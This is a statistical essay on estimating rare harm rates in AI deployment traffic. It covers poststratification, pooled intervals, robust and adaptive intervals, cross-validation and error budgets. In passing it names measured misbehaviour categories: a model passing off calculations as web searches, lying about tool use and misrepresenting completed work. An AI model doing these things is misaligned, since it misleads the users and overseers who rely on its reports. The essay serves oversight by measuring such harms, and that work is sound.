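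A model that better reflected the uncertainty would add an interaction for the Spanish API cell. If that term also has a standard deviation of 0.5, the cell's rate could plausibly be from 22 to 153 per 100,000, even if the other effects were known exactly. The total would then range from about 38 to 52. Labelling ten times as many turns in the other three cells would not narrow this range, because it comes entirely from the prior. If one API customer ran a Spanish-language propaganda service that raised the cell's true rate to 500, the true total would be about 86.

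A modest sample from the empty cell would help much more. If the team labelled 5,000 turns there and found no cases, the rule of three would put an upper limit of about 60 per 100,000 on the cell's rate, and the cell would add at most about 6 per 100,000 to the total. Publishing the share of the estimate that comes from unsampled cells, here 14%, would also show readers how much of it depends on extrapolation.

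### How many labels a cell needs

MRP corrects the mix only to the extent that the model can tell the cells apart. Si (2022), in *On the Use of Auxiliary Variables in Multilevel Regression and Poststratification*, derives an approximation for a simple model without covariates:

$$\tilde\theta_j\approx\frac{\bar y_j+\delta_j\,\bar y_s}{1+\delta_j},\qquad \delta_j=\frac{\sigma_j^2}{n_j\,\sigma_\theta^2}.$$

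Here $\bar y_j$ is the average in cell $j$, $\bar y_s$ is the unweighted average of the whole sample, $n_j$ is the number of observations in the cell, $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance within the cell and $\sigma_\theta$ is the spread of true rates between cells. This is the usual shrinkage formula, with a weight of $1/(1+\delta_j)$ on the cell's own data. If all cells are sparse, their estimates end up near the sample average. Weighting them by their true sizes then changes almost nothing, so MRP returns approximately the uncorrected sample average.

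A cell's own data get half the weight when $\delta_j=1$. Reaching that point takes 25 respondents for an opinion that half of people hold, with a spread of 10 percentage points between cells. It takes 10,000 labelled turns for a harm with a rate of 40 per 100,000 and a spread of 20 per 100,000, and about 108,000 for self-harm, which has a rate of 3.7 per 100,000 and a spread of half that. A safety team would therefore learn almost nothing about a cell from a few dozen turns, though a pollster can learn a good deal from that many people.

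Covariates reduce the problem because they let the model pull estimates for sparse cells toward a better value than the sample average. Good covariates therefore matter even more for rare harms than they do in polling.

### Do the assumptions hold for AI traffic?

MRP needs correct cell totals. A developer has an advantage over pollsters, who depend on a census or a large survey, because its server logs record exactly which product was used. Other variables are less certain, since a classifier has to detect the language and topic, and a virtual private network can disguise a user's region. If people can download a model and run it on their own hardware, the developer has no logs of that use and can't include it in the weights.

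Analysts usually treat cell totals as exact even when they are estimates, which can be a serious mistake. In one of Si's simulations, the overall estimate had a root-mean-square error of 0.05 when the cell totals were known. Estimating them from a reference sample of 1,000 people raised the error to 2.87. A few extreme samples probably explain much of that increase, since the average standard error was only 0.30.

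MRP also assumes that, within a cell, the turns that can enter the sample have the same harm rate as the turns that can't. Let $\psi_j$ be the share of cell $j$'s turns that can enter the sample, $\bar Y_{jR}$ the harm rate among them and $\bar Y_{jM}$ the rate among the rest. For poststratification with plenty of data, Si gives the bias as

$$\sum_j\frac{N_j}{N}(1-\psi_j)\left(\bar Y_{jR}-\bar Y_{jM}\right).$$

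Users who opt out of data use may have a different harm rate from other users in the same cell, which would bias the estimate. Suppose they write 30% of the turns in every cell and their harm rate is twice that of other users. The true rate is then 1.3 times the measured one, so the estimate is 23% too low. Finer cells by language or region don't help, because each cell still contains both opted-out users and others. The estimate could also be too high, because lawyers and doctors with confidential work have a reason to opt out, as do people who hide what they are doing.

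If its privacy terms permit, a developer could run an automated judge on opted-out turns and keep only the total number of flags. The ratio of flag rates between opted-out and opted-in users would roughly indicate how much their harm rates differ, although the judge may make different mistakes on each group.

Harm rates for business and API traffic are harder to estimate. Williams and colleagues excluded ChatGPT Enterprise and the API, so their data can't be used to estimate the effects of those products. A model fitted to such data would assign them an average product effect of zero, with a spread learned from other products. But companies that build on an API write their own instructions for the model and may add or omit safety filters. One customer can also send a large share of all the turns in a cell. Chat data provide little information about these differences, so a published rate for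 the chat product alone would be more accurate than a total that includes the API.

Adversarial users can easily change their language, region or account type. Pollsters rarely have this problem, because voters don't change their age to avoid a poll. In the four-cell example, suppose the developer tightens its filters for English chat, and people looking for hateful content move to the Spanish API, shifting 10 harmful turns per 100,000 turns of all traffic. A new sample of the same design would contain about four cases from English chat instead of 12, and the estimated total would fall from 42 to about 27 per 100,000. The developer would report a success, although the true total hadn't changed and the harm had moved to the cell that nobody samples. The best protection is to label a small random sample from every cell, including ones that have always looked safe.

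### Choosing cells that predict harm

Good cell variables predict the harm, and the most useful ones also predict which turns enter the sample. Kennedy, Vehtari and Gelman (2024), in *Model validation for aggregate inferences in out-of-sample prediction*, call these "bias variables" and distinguish them from "precision variables", which predict the outcome but are little related to selection. Omitting a bias variable shifts the population estimate, whereas omitting a precision variable mostly makes it less precise.

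Language and region may be fairly weak predictors for harm reporting. Topic is probably much better, because Sharma and colleagues found problems much more often in conversations about relationships than in those about software development. A risk score from an existing safety classifier should be better still. A developer can compute both topic and risk score for all the traffic it is allowed to process automatically, then count the turns in each range of scores. These variables would also account for some differences between opted-in and opted-out users, if the developer is allowed to score both groups.

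Ordinary checks of a model's accuracy can favour the wrong variables. Kennedy and colleagues show why with an example of two people whose true values are both 0. One model predicts 0 and 1, and the other predicts −2 and 2. The first is more accurate for individuals, but the second gets the average right. They propose leaving out one cell at a time, predicting it from the others, and summing the weighted errors before squaring, so that errors in opposite directions can cancel. In their simulations, these scores ranked the models correctly but understated the size of the errors. For self-harm, a team would have little to compare its predictions with, because most left-out cells would contain no cases.

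### The record in opinion research

MRP's best-known success used a very unrepresentative sample. In *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, Wang, Rothschild and colleagues surveyed Xbox users about the 2012 US presidential election. Of the 345,858 respondents, 93% were men, compared with 47% of the electorate, and 65% were aged 18 to 29, compared with 19%. Mitt Romney lost the election, but the raw answers pointed to a landslide in his favour.

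The researchers divided voters into 176,256 cells by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote, and took the cell sizes from the 2008 exit polls. On the day before the election, the adjusted estimate of Barack Obama's share was within 0.6 percentage points of the result. Across the 51 races for electoral votes, the average error was 2.5 points. Even for women aged 65 and over, who are probably rare among games console users, the estimate was 49.5%, close to the exit poll's 48.5%.

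This is strong evidence that MRP can correct a very skewed sample. However, party and past vote predict a person's next vote extremely well, and a developer may have no equally good predictor of harm. The sample also included about 24,000 women, and each woman's answer was informative because the vote was close to even, whereas self-harm would appear about once in 24,000 turns.

A change in the mix of people sampled can shift an estimate even when opinions are stable. Polls in 2012 showed large swings after the first presidential debate, but Gelman, Goel and colleagues found in *The Mythical Swing Voter* that campaign events changed who answered the polls more than how people intended to vote. A measured harm rate could swing in the same way if, for example, a news story about chatbots prompted many cautious users to opt out of data use.

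With smaller samples, the results are much less consistent. Buttice and Highton (2013), in *How Does Multilevel Regression and Poststratification Perform with Conventional National Surveys?*, tested MRP on more cases and a greater range of opinions than earlier work had. In a reply that Gelman (2013) published on his blog, they say that MRP's performance is highly variable with national surveys of about 1,500 people, and that an analyst with a single sample can hardly judge the quality of the estimates without knowing the true values. This should worry developers, who have no equivalent of an election result to check their estimates against because nobody ever counts all the harmful turns.

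Weak covariates probably explain many of the failures. Si reran a study by Richard Valliant in which MRP had done worse than other methods, and found that the study's covariates had little relation to the outcome. The model therefore underestimated the differences between cells and pulled their estimates too close to the overall mean. Pew Research Center likewise found that the accuracy of its adjusted online polls depended much more on which variables it adjusted for than on the method, and that political variables worked better than demographics alone.

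A structured prior can help when a variable has a natural order. The standard model treats 12 age bands as unrelated, while the priors of Gao and colleagues pull each band toward its neighbour. Gao and colleagues tested these priors on simulated polls in which older people made up between 5% and 82% of the sample. With 100 respondents and heavy oversampling of older people, one of the priors reduced the bias for middle-aged people by nearly 10 percentage points. With 1,000 respondents the reduction was a few points, and with only three or six age bands there was no significant difference. AI traffic also has ordered variables, such as account age, conversation length and a classifier's risk score. A structured prior on these seems worth trying, especially because harm data are so sparse.

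### When the intervals fail

The most serious problem appeared in Si's simulations, where the intervals around the estimates were often far too narrow. The simulated population had 50,000 people. Each sample contained 1,000 people with internet access, and younger people were more likely to take part. The outcome depended on age, race, education, income and two interactions among these variables. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true average.

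| Model | Whole population | Aged 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Correct model, all cells | 94% | 94% |
| Correct model, sampled cells only | 68% | 73% |
| Interactions left out, all cells | 33% | 13% |
| Interactions left out, estimated chance of selection added | 86% | 81% |

The model in the third row used all four of the right variables and the correct cell totals. It failed only because it assumed that the variables' effects were additive. This was a harsh test because the interactions in the simulation were strong, but a developer with 152 cases has to leave interactions out or take them largely from a prior.

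Adding each cell's estimated chance of selection to the model, as in the last row, is a sensible precaution because it lets the model capture differences between cells with low chances of selection and the rest. But it doesn't fully solve the problem, since coverage for people aged 45 to 54 was only 60%. It also can't help with products from which the developer has no labels.

Si's analysis of real data shows a similar problem. The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development study tested 11,875 American children, who fell into 1,517 of 4,800 possible cells. Weighting only those cells, Si estimated an average cognition score of 85.32 for all US children of that age (95% interval 85.23 to 85.40). Using the 3,128 cells that appear in census data gave 86.00 (85.94 to 86.07). The choice of cells changed the estimate by 0.68, several times the width of either interval.

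### How well harm rates carry over between sets of conversations

No published study appears to have used MRP to estimate harm rates in AI traffic. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) comes fairly close to the regression step. It fits a mixed model, with partially pooled effects, to 82,256 human ratings of how harmful eight AI models' replies were. But all the models answered the same adversarial prompts, so the results describe behaviour on those prompts, not in ordinary use.

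Two OpenAI studies from 2026 provide direct evidence on whether a rate measured on one set of conversations applies to another, though they don't use MRP either. Williams and colleagues call their method deployment simulation. They take a random sample of conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a user's message and let the new model write the next reply. An AI judge labels the replies, and the share that shows a given harm is the forecast. After the release, the same judge labels the new model's replies in real traffic.

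Over three releases and 20 categories, the forecasts and the later rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale. The forecasts were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, so a forecast of 10 per 100,000 might precede an actual rate of 17.5 or 5.7. When the researchers instead started from WildChat, the public collection that volunteers contributed to in 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44.

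That is a surprisingly small loss for conversations two to three years old. But some predictions were much further off than the average. Sheahan and Carroll report that 95% of WildChat predictions were within about a factor of 11 of the real rate. WildChat is better for comparing models. For a given category, the ranking of models on WildChat had an average correlation of 0.57 with their ranking in production.

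### Which of these errors could reweighting repair?

MRP can correct only errors that come from the mix of conversations. Williams and colleagues separated these from errors in the simulation itself by also running GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. Let $r(5.4\to5.2)$ be the harm rate when GPT-5.4 continues conversations from the GPT-5.2 period, and $r(5.4\to5.4)$ the rate when it continues its own. Then

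$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{actual rate}}=\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{\text{actual rate}}.$$

The first ratio shows the effect of using older conversations, and the second shows how much the simulated environment differed from the real product, for example in how the model's tools responded. The two can partly cancel each other out.

The largest errors came mostly from the environment. The worst was for calculator hacking, in which the model passes off calculations as web searches. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. So even perfect reweighting of the old conversations would have raised the calculator-hacking forecast to at most about 4.3 per 100,000, roughly an eighth of the actual rate.

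Making the simulated environment more realistic is an engineering task. Williams and colleagues suspect that most of the error arose because their simulation generated replies through different software from the real product. They have since fixed this. For coding agents, they had another AI model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a judge shown a real and a simulated ending mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After they gave the imitator the original conversation, a copy of the code and other aids, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

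Errors from the mix of conversations are smaller here, but they are the kind that MRP might reduce. If users discuss relationships more often in March than in December, a developer could keep the December conversations and weight them by the March topic shares. Using more recent conversations, as Williams and colleagues suggest, has much the same effect and also accounts for changes within topics. The factor of 2.5 applies to successive models in one chat product, so it may be far too low for a move from chat to the API.

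WildChat's shortcomings are partly of this kind. About 67% of the sampled conversations had two user turns or fewer, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. An outside auditor could give short conversations less weight, but would need to know how common they are in current traffic. A developer could publish turn counts by topic, length and language without releasing any conversations, which would give outside researchers the cell totals they need to try MRP.

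Reweighting would do little for the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agentic use, in which a model works through a long task with tools. These categories include lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work. Raw error factors for the six were about 37 times as large as for the others. The six also did significantly worse on a score that allows for sampling noise, which can inflate raw ratios when counts are small. WildChat contains few conversations in which an AI edits files or runs programs, so the cells for those conversations are nearly empty, and reweighting ordinary chats provides no evidence about them. The exception is calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, which occurred about as often on WildChat as in that model's deployment, presumably because people were already asking chatbots to do arithmetic in 2023.

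## What an interval around a pooled estimate promises

A pooled estimate needs an interval as much as a direct estimate does, but "95%" can mean something weaker for it. Pooled intervals usually contain the true rate about 95% of the time when averaged over many categories, but for one unusual category they can miss it almost every time. In the eleven-category example, the unusual category is extremism, whose rate rose fivefold between models, so the pooled interval hides the change that a safety report most needs to show.

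### Three meanings of 95%

Let $I_c$ be the interval for category $c$, and imagine drawing many fresh samples of 50,000 turns while the true rates stay fixed. Coverage for each category means that, whatever the true rates are,

$$P(r_c\in I_c\mid r_1,\dots,r_{11})\ge 0.95\quad\text{for every } c.$$

The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval meets this standard when the sampling is random and the labels are correct. Average coverage is a weaker standard:

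$$\frac{1}{11}\sum_{c=1}^{11}P(r_c\in I_c\mid r_1,\dots,r_{11})\ge 0.95.$$

Ten categories with coverage of 100% and one with 45% would satisfy it.

A 95% Bayesian interval has a 95% probability of containing the true rate, given the observed counts and the model. This probability does not refer to repeated sampling, and it is only as reliable as the prior. If the true rates came from that prior, 95% of the intervals would also contain the true rate over many repeated draws of both rates and samples.

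Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2020), in *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*, defend average coverage by arguing that anyone who pools has already accepted worse estimates for some units in exchange for better ones overall, so it is natural to make the same trade with intervals. This is reasonable when the units matter about equally and errors in one can offset errors in another. It is much less convincing for harm rates, because a good interval for violence doesn't make up for missing a rise in extremism.

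### The extremism interval

The pooled model for extremism started from the GPT-5.2 rate of 0.9 per 100,000 and a prior with shape $\alpha=4$. That prior has the same effect as an earlier sample of 444,444 turns with four cases. Adding the new sample of 50,000 turns, also with four cases, gives

$$r\mid K=4\ \sim\ \text{Gamma}(8,\ 494{,}444).$$

The middle 95% of a gamma distribution with shape 8 and rate 1 runs from 3.45 to 14.42. Dividing by 494,444 gives an interval from 0.7 to 2.9 per 100,000, which excludes the true rate of 4.6. According to the model, the chance that the rate is 4.6 or higher is about 0.01%.

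The exact interval, which uses only the four new cases, is 2.2 to 20.5 per 100,000. It contains the true rate, but it is eight times as wide.

The pooled interval still misses the true rate when a better prediction replaces the old rate. With the forecast of 1.3 per 100,000 by Williams and colleagues, the interval is 1.0 to 4.0.

The pooled interval for extremism would miss the true rate of 4.6 in almost every sample, not just the fictional one. It contains 4.6 only when the sample has at least 11 extremism cases. The average is 2.3 cases, and only about three samples in 100,000 have 11 or more. Coverage is 73% for emotional reliance and 87% for hate, two categories whose rates also more than doubled, and between 94% and 100% for the other eight. The average over all eleven categories is 85%, so this prior fails even the weaker standard. In the fictional sample, the looser prior with $\alpha=1.5$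 gives an extremism interval of 0.9 to 5.1, which just contains the true rate. Over repeated samples, however, its coverage is only 20% for extremism and averages 88% over all eleven categories.

These failures would be hard to notice, because ten of the eleven pooled intervals in the fictional sample contain the true rate, about as many as expected from 95% intervals.

### How coverage depends on distance from the prediction

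When direct estimates follow a bell curve, the coverage for one unit has a formula. Burris and Hoff (2018), in *Exact adaptive confidence intervals for small areas*, derive it for the Fay-Herriot model. Let $\delta$ be the gap between a unit's true value and the model's prediction, $\sigma^2$ the sampling variance of its direct estimate, and $\tau^2$ the variance of true values around the predictions. With $\Phi$ for the normal cumulative probability, the coverage of the pooled 95% interval is

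$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sigma\delta}{\tau^2}+1.96\sqrt{1+\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sigma\delta}{\tau^2}-1.96\sqrt{1+\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}}\right).$$

If the two variances are equal, coverage is 99% for a unit at its prediction, 78% for a unit two standard deviations ($\tau$) away, and 41% for a unit three away. Averaged over a normal distribution of true values, coverage is exactly 95%, because the higher coverage of units near their predictions offsets the lower coverage of units far from them.

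The shortfall can be mild when the units are fairly similar. Yu and Hoff (2016), in *Adaptive multigroup confidence intervals with constant coverage*, simulated surveys of household radon, a radioactive gas, in 82 Minnesota counties. Coverage of the pooled intervals ranged from about 91% to 98% by county and averaged about 95%. Burris and Hoff still consider this kind of shortfall dangerous, because counties with extreme radon levels are the ones that need action. The problem is worse for harm categories, because one model release can multiply a rate.

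Having few categories adds another source of error, because simple empirical Bayes intervals treat the fitted prior as known. According to *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation* (2012), a review of the field, the coverage error of early intervals of this type shrinks in proportion to $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of areas. That error is small with hundreds of counties but may not be with eleven harm categories.

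### Heavier tails and limits on movement

The most direct remedy is a prior that allows for occasional large changes. Suppose the team assigns a 90% probability to an ordinary change, using the prior with $\alpha=4$, and 10% to a large change, using an exponential prior whose mean is five times the old rate. Four extremism cases are about 30 times as likely under a large change as under an ordinary one, so the probability of a large change rises from 10% to 77%. The estimated rate becomes 5.7 per 100,000, with an interval from 1.0 to 13.6.

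This barely widens the intervals for categories that haven't changed much. The self-harm interval widens by about 2%, because one case is close to the number expected from the old rate. But the heavy tail helps only when the data show signs of a change. About a third of samples would contain no extremism case or just one, and the model would then estimate little change. Coverage for extremism is 66%, far better than before but well short of 95%. The team must also choose the 10% and the factor of five before seeing the counts. *Adaptively Robust Small Area Estimation* (2021) instead uses a tuning parameter to balance robustness to unusual areas against efficiency.

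Another remedy limits how far pooling can move an estimate, as Efron and Morris did for baseball players. A simple rule for intervals is to publish the exact interval whenever the pooled estimate falls outside it. The rule works in the fictional sample, where the pooled estimate of 1.6 is below the exact lower limit of 2.2. But 80% of repeated samples contain three extremism cases or fewer. In those samples the pooled estimate lies inside the exact interval, so the team publishes the pooled interval, which misses the true rate. Coverage under this rule is only 19%.

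### Robust empirical Bayes intervals

Armstrong and colleagues keep the usual pooled estimate and widen the interval to allow for the bias that pooling introduces. Their units have direct estimates with standard errors $\sigma_i$, and $\mu_2$ is the average squared gap between the true values and the predictions. The weight on a unit's own data is $w_i=\mu_2/(\mu_2+\sigma_i^2)$. The ordinary and robust intervals are

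$$\hat\theta_i\pm1.96\sqrt{w_i}\,\sigma_i\qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat\theta_i\pm \text{cva}\!\left(\sigma_i^2/\mu_2,\ \kappa\right)w_i\,\sigma_i.$$

The ordinary interval assumes that the gaps follow a bell curve. For the robust one, the analyst proceeds in three steps.

1. Estimate $\mu_2$ from the data, along with the kurtosis $\kappa$, which measures how much of the variation comes from extreme gaps.
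2. Among all distributions of gaps with those two values, find the one that would make the interval miss most often.
3. Choose the critical value $\text{cva}$ so that even under this distribution the interval misses only 5% of the time.

Without the bell-curve assumption, the coverage of an ordinary pooled 95% interval can fall to 74%, even averaged over units. Coverage can drop most when pooling is strong. Armstrong and colleagues give a rule of thumb that the loss is below 5 percentage points when $w_i$ is at least 0.3. Under the prior with $\alpha=4$, mental health just meets this threshold, and extremism, at 0.10, is the only category that fails it. The rule assumes normal errors, so it is a rough guide for counts.

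Robust intervals are moderately wider than ordinary pooled ones. If the gaps follow a bell curve, the robust interval is at most 11.4% wider when $w_i$ is at least 0.1, and up to 39% wider when the weight is smaller. Armstrong and colleagues applied the robust method to estimates of how growing up in each of 595 US areas affects a child's later income. For children of poorer parents, the 90% robust intervals extended an average of 0.195 income percentiles on either side, compared with 0.123 for ordinary pooled intervals and 0.786 for direct ones.

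Robust intervals still guarantee only average coverage. At a weight of 0.1, if the analyst uses only $\mu_2$ and puts no limit on extreme gaps, the robust interval is about 1.85 times as long as the ordinary one. Stretching the extremism interval by that factor would put its upper limit just under 4 per 100,000, still below 4.6. Armstrong and colleagues find that coverage is too low for much the same units where poor predictions make the pooled point estimate worse than the direct one. They also provide a version for Poisson counts, but their simulations had at least 100 units, and eleven categories are too few to estimate the kurtosis reliably.

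Average coverage over all categories also doesn't apply to a subset that someone picks because of its results. If a report discusses only the categories with the highest estimates, the intervals need a further correction, which Armstrong and colleagues derive for normal data.

### Intervals with full coverage for every category

Yu and Hoff take a different approach that borrows information without giving up coverage for any group. An ordinary 95% interval consists of all the candidate values that a statistical test doesn't reject. Each test has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting the true value, usually split equally between estimates that are too high and estimates that are too low. The split can differ from one candidate to another without affecting coverage. If $y$ is the direct estimate and $z_p$ the $p$-quantile of the normal distribution, the interval is

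$$\left\{\theta:\ y+\sigma z_{0.05(1-s(\theta))}<\theta<y+\sigma z_{1-0.05\,s(\theta)}\right\}.$$

The function $s(\theta)$, between 0 and 1, sets the split, and a constant value of one half gives the ordinary interval. Yu and Hoff choose $s$ to make the interval as short as possible on average if the group's true value is near what a pooled model predicts. They fit that model to the other groups only, so a bad model makes the interval longer but doesn't reduce its coverage. They call the method "frequentist, assisted by Bayes".

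Armstrong and colleagues note that 95% intervals that keep full coverage for every unit can be at most 15% shorter on average than direct intervals when the sampling variance is known. In Burris and Hoff's simulations, the reduction ranged from 0.4% to 13.2%. In the most favourable setting, the average width was 3.92 for direct intervals, 3.40 for Burris and Hoff's and 2.39 for ordinary pooled intervals. In radon data from 196 counties in four states, the reduction was 23% to 26%. Many of these counties had fewer than ten sampled homes, so their variances were uncertain too, and borrowing information about the variances probably explains why the reduction exceeded 15%.

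Burris and Hoff leave counts to future work, but a crude version for harm rates is easy to construct. It rejects candidate rates above the old rate only when the count is too low, and candidates below the old rate only when the count is too high, using the whole 5% in each case. This shrinks the self-harm interval from 0.05–11.1 to 0.1–9.5 per 100,000, and the mental health interval from 0–7.4 to 0–6.0.

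The table compares the results for extremism, again per 100,000 turns.

| Method | Interval from four cases | Coverage of the true rate, 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, $\alpha=4$ | 0.7 to 2.9 | below 0.01% |
| Pooled, $\alpha=1.5$ | 0.9 to 5.1 | 20% |
| Pooled, heavier tail | 1.0 to 13.6 | 66% |
| Pooled, or exact if they conflict | 2.2 to 20.5 | 19% |
| Unequal split of the 5% | 0.9 to 18.3 | 100% |
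| Exact | 2.2 to 20.5 | 99% |

Although its coverage doesn't reveal this, the unequal split provides almost no evidence of a rise in the extremism rate, because its lower limit is the old rate itself. Even 20 cases would leave the lower limit at 0.9. A more gradual change in the split would reduce this problem, but the method is always least informative where the prediction is wrong. The exact interval is wider but better for detecting a rise in a serious harm.

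### Comparing methods without knowing the true rates

Calculating any of these coverage figures requires the true rates, which a developer never knows. Cross-validation is the usual substitute. The developer divides its labelled turns at random into, say, five parts (folds), computes the pooled estimates from four of them, and compares the results with the direct estimates from the fifth. It repeats this, holding out each fold in turn, and averages the squared differences.

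This naive score overstates the error because the held-out direct estimate is noisy. With a fold of 10,000 turns, the direct estimate for self-harm has a standard error of 6.1 per 100,000. Even a perfect estimator would therefore appear to have an error of about 6.1 per 100,000, which is larger than the self-harm rate.

Kawano and colleagues correct the score in two stages. Let $\hat v$ be the variance of the held-out direct estimates across folds, and $\hat c$ their covariance with the pooled estimates fitted without them. Let $d$ be the sampling variance of the full-sample direct estimate $\hat\theta^{\text{direct}}$, and $\hat\theta^{M}$ the estimate from method $M$. The debiased score is

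$$S_{\text{debiased}}=S_{\text{naive}}-\hat v+2\hat c-d+2\,\text{Cov}\!\left(\hat\theta^{\text{direct}},\hat\theta^{M}\right).$$

The terms $\hat v$ and $\hat c$ remove the effects of splitting the sample. The last two terms correct for chance error that all the folds share. If the whole sample happens to contain too few cases, the held-out folds also have too few on average, so a method that copies the direct estimate looks better than it is. The covariance term penalizes this copying.

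Kawano and colleagues tested the score on the PRISM satisfaction ratings, where they knew the true average in each of the 63 groups. They compared seven estimators in 100 samples. They also tried dividing the same number of labels between two separate samples, one for fitting and one for checking.

| Procedure | True error of the chosen estimator | Rank correlation with the true ordering | Reported error divided by true error |
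|---|---|---|---|
| Debiased score | 1.54 | 0.89 | 1.07 |
| Naive score | 1.53 | 0.88 | 4.00 |
| Two samples, 50/50 | 1.56 | 0.78 | 2.59 |
| Two samples, 80/20 | 1.68 | 0.62 | 3.54 |

The naive score chose estimators just as well, but its reported error made the results look four times worse than they were. The factor of 1.07 comes from repeated samples, and a single sample can be further off. In the sample that Kawano and colleagues present in detail, the debiased score estimated the best estimator's error at 1.09 points, but that estimator's true error over repeated samples was 1.53.

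*Design-Based Cross-Validation for Comparing Small Area Estimators* is more cautious. Its score includes the correction for splitting but not the one for shared luck. Instead it bounds how much shared luck could distort a comparison between two methods, and calls the comparison inconclusive when their scores differ by less than

$$t=2\sqrt{2\,\text{Var}(\hat\theta^{\text{direct}})\left[\text{Var}(\hat\theta^{M_1})+\text{Var}(\hat\theta^{M_2})\right]}.$$

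In all 50 simulated surveys of literacy across ten Zambian provinces, this procedure rejected a model that pooled far too strongly, but its comparison of two reasonable models was inconclusive. On the PRISM data, Kawano and colleagues found that it was inconclusive for every pair of estimators.

The Zambian simulations also tested the common practice of leaving out one whole area and predicting it from the others. The overpooled model scored better on this check in all 50 surveys. The check measures how well a model predicts areas with no data, which is a different task from improving estimates for areas that have some. Leaving out a whole harm category would have the same problem, although the check may suit traffic cells that have no samples.

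### Validation with fewer than five cases

With four cases and five folds, at least one fold has no case, and a single case in a fold of 10,000 turns gives a rate of 10 per 100,000. The scores then contain very little information, because splitting so few cases into folds adds no information about the rate. For a method that gives a fixed answer, such as the old rate, subtracting $\hat v$ leaves only the squared distance between that answer and the full-sample direct estimate, which for self-harm is based on one case.

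The scoring can fail badly, as it does for mental health, where every fold has zero cases. The direct estimate of zero matches all the held-out data, and its estimated sampling variance is also zero, so its debiased score is zero, which implies a perfect estimate. The old rate of 3.5 per 100,000 scores worse, at 12.25, although it is much closer to the true 5.2. If the team instead computes the variance from the old rate, as it would for a Fay-Herriot model, $d$ is 7.0. The direct estimate then scores 7.0 and the old rate 5.25, which is the right order. But the comparison is now partly circular, because the old rate is both a candidate and part of the scoring.

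Even with the correct variance, the score for one rare category is too noisy to use. For self-harm, the true squared error is about 2 for the old rate and 7.4 for the direct estimate, but the old rate's score has a standard deviation of about 11 over repeated samples. The threshold in *Design-Based Cross-Validation for Comparing Small Area Estimators* leads to the same conclusion, because it is about 22 for comparing the direct and pooled estimates of self-harm, while the true difference in squared error is about 5.5. The authors leave extreme sparsity as an open question.

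Averaging the scores over many rare categories would reduce the noise, but there are only eleven, and sexual content would dominate an unweighted average of squared errors. A more promising test is to make common categories artificially rare. A team could keep a random 2,500 of its 50,000 turns, leaving two or three cases of sexual content on average, and check how well the pooled method recovers the full-sample estimate. Repeating this thousands of times would also show how often the intervals contain that estimate. This would test the method at realistic counts, but it can't show that rare harms change between models in the same way as common ones.

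Predictive checks need no held-out data. In a prior predictive check, the prior with $\alpha=4$ gives four or more extremism cases a probability of 0.3%. A posterior predictive check first updates the model with the observed count and then simulates new counts, which raises the probability to 1.4%. This check is more lenient because the same four cases are used both to fit the model and to test it. The prior check therefore gives a better warning for rare harms, but it is still weak. If extremism rose fivefold, only about 40% of samples would produce a count with a probability below 5%.

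Varying the prior shows which conclusions depend on it. Between $\alpha=4$ and $\alpha=1.5$, the self-harm estimate moves only from 3.9 to 3.1 per 100,000. The extremism estimate ranges from 1.6 with the tightest prior to 5.7 with the heavier-tailed prior. When reasonable priors give such different estimates, evaluators should publish the range and label more turns.

The cross-validation scores don't test the intervals, because they measure only the error of point estimates. Kawano and colleagues could check their intervals because they knew the true averages. On their benchmark data, between 93% and 95% of nominal 95% intervals contained the true value, but this is an average over task types. They also used an interval score, which is the interval's width plus 40 times the distance by which it misses the true value. Lower is better, so a narrow interval that misses can score far worse than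 a wide one that contains the true value. For extremism, the pooled interval scores about 70 and the exact interval about 18.

### A budget of uncertainty

Even an interval with perfect coverage accounts only for sampling error. Judge errors, missing traffic and changed definitions can shift a rate by more than sampling error does, so a report should state a range for the effect of each. Published comparisons can easily leave these errors out. For example, when OpenAI tested predictions from public chats, it treated production rates from about 200,000 or more conversations per model as the ground truth, although those rates also have sampling and judging errors.

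The table combines sources of error in the extremism estimate, using invented but plausible assumptions. In this example, the four cases are a judge's flags that nobody has checked. Each row adds one source of error to those above it, using the most extreme values in both directions. The last column shows the same calculation for a sample a hundred times as large, with 400 flags. All rates are per 100,000 turns.

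| Source of error | Assumption | Range, 50,000 turns | Range, 5 million turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Exact 95% interval | 2.2 to 20.5 | 7.2 to 8.8 |
| Judge | Sensitivity 70% to 95%, up to 2 false positives | 0.2 to 29 | 5.5 to 13 |
| Traffic left out | 30% of turns, with half to three times the measured rate | 0.2 to 47 | 4.7 to 20 |
| Definition | Old wording would exclude up to a quarter of cases | 0.1 to 47 | 3.5 to 20 |

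These ranges are pessimistic because the worst cases are unlikely to all occur together. A team could instead assign a probability distribution to each assumption and simulate the total. But errors in the assumptions are not independent draws, so they don't cancel as data accumulate. Labelling a hundred times as many turns shrinks the sampling range to almost nothing but still leaves the rate uncertain by a factor of nearly six.

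Judge error includes disagreement among the people who supply the trusted labels. Kawano and colleagues point out that survey statisticians treat this disagreement as measurement error and include it in the uncertainty of the estimate. If two reviewers disagree about one of four extremism cases, the direct estimate is 6 or 8 per 100,000 depending on who is right.

The definition matters mainly for comparisons over time. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) uses OpenAI's figures on suicide-related conversations to estimate that undesired replies became nearly half as common per conversation while use roughly tripled, so total harm grew. The paper states that this conclusion assumes consistent measurement. A developer that rewrites a definition can check the assumption by labelling the same turns under both versions.

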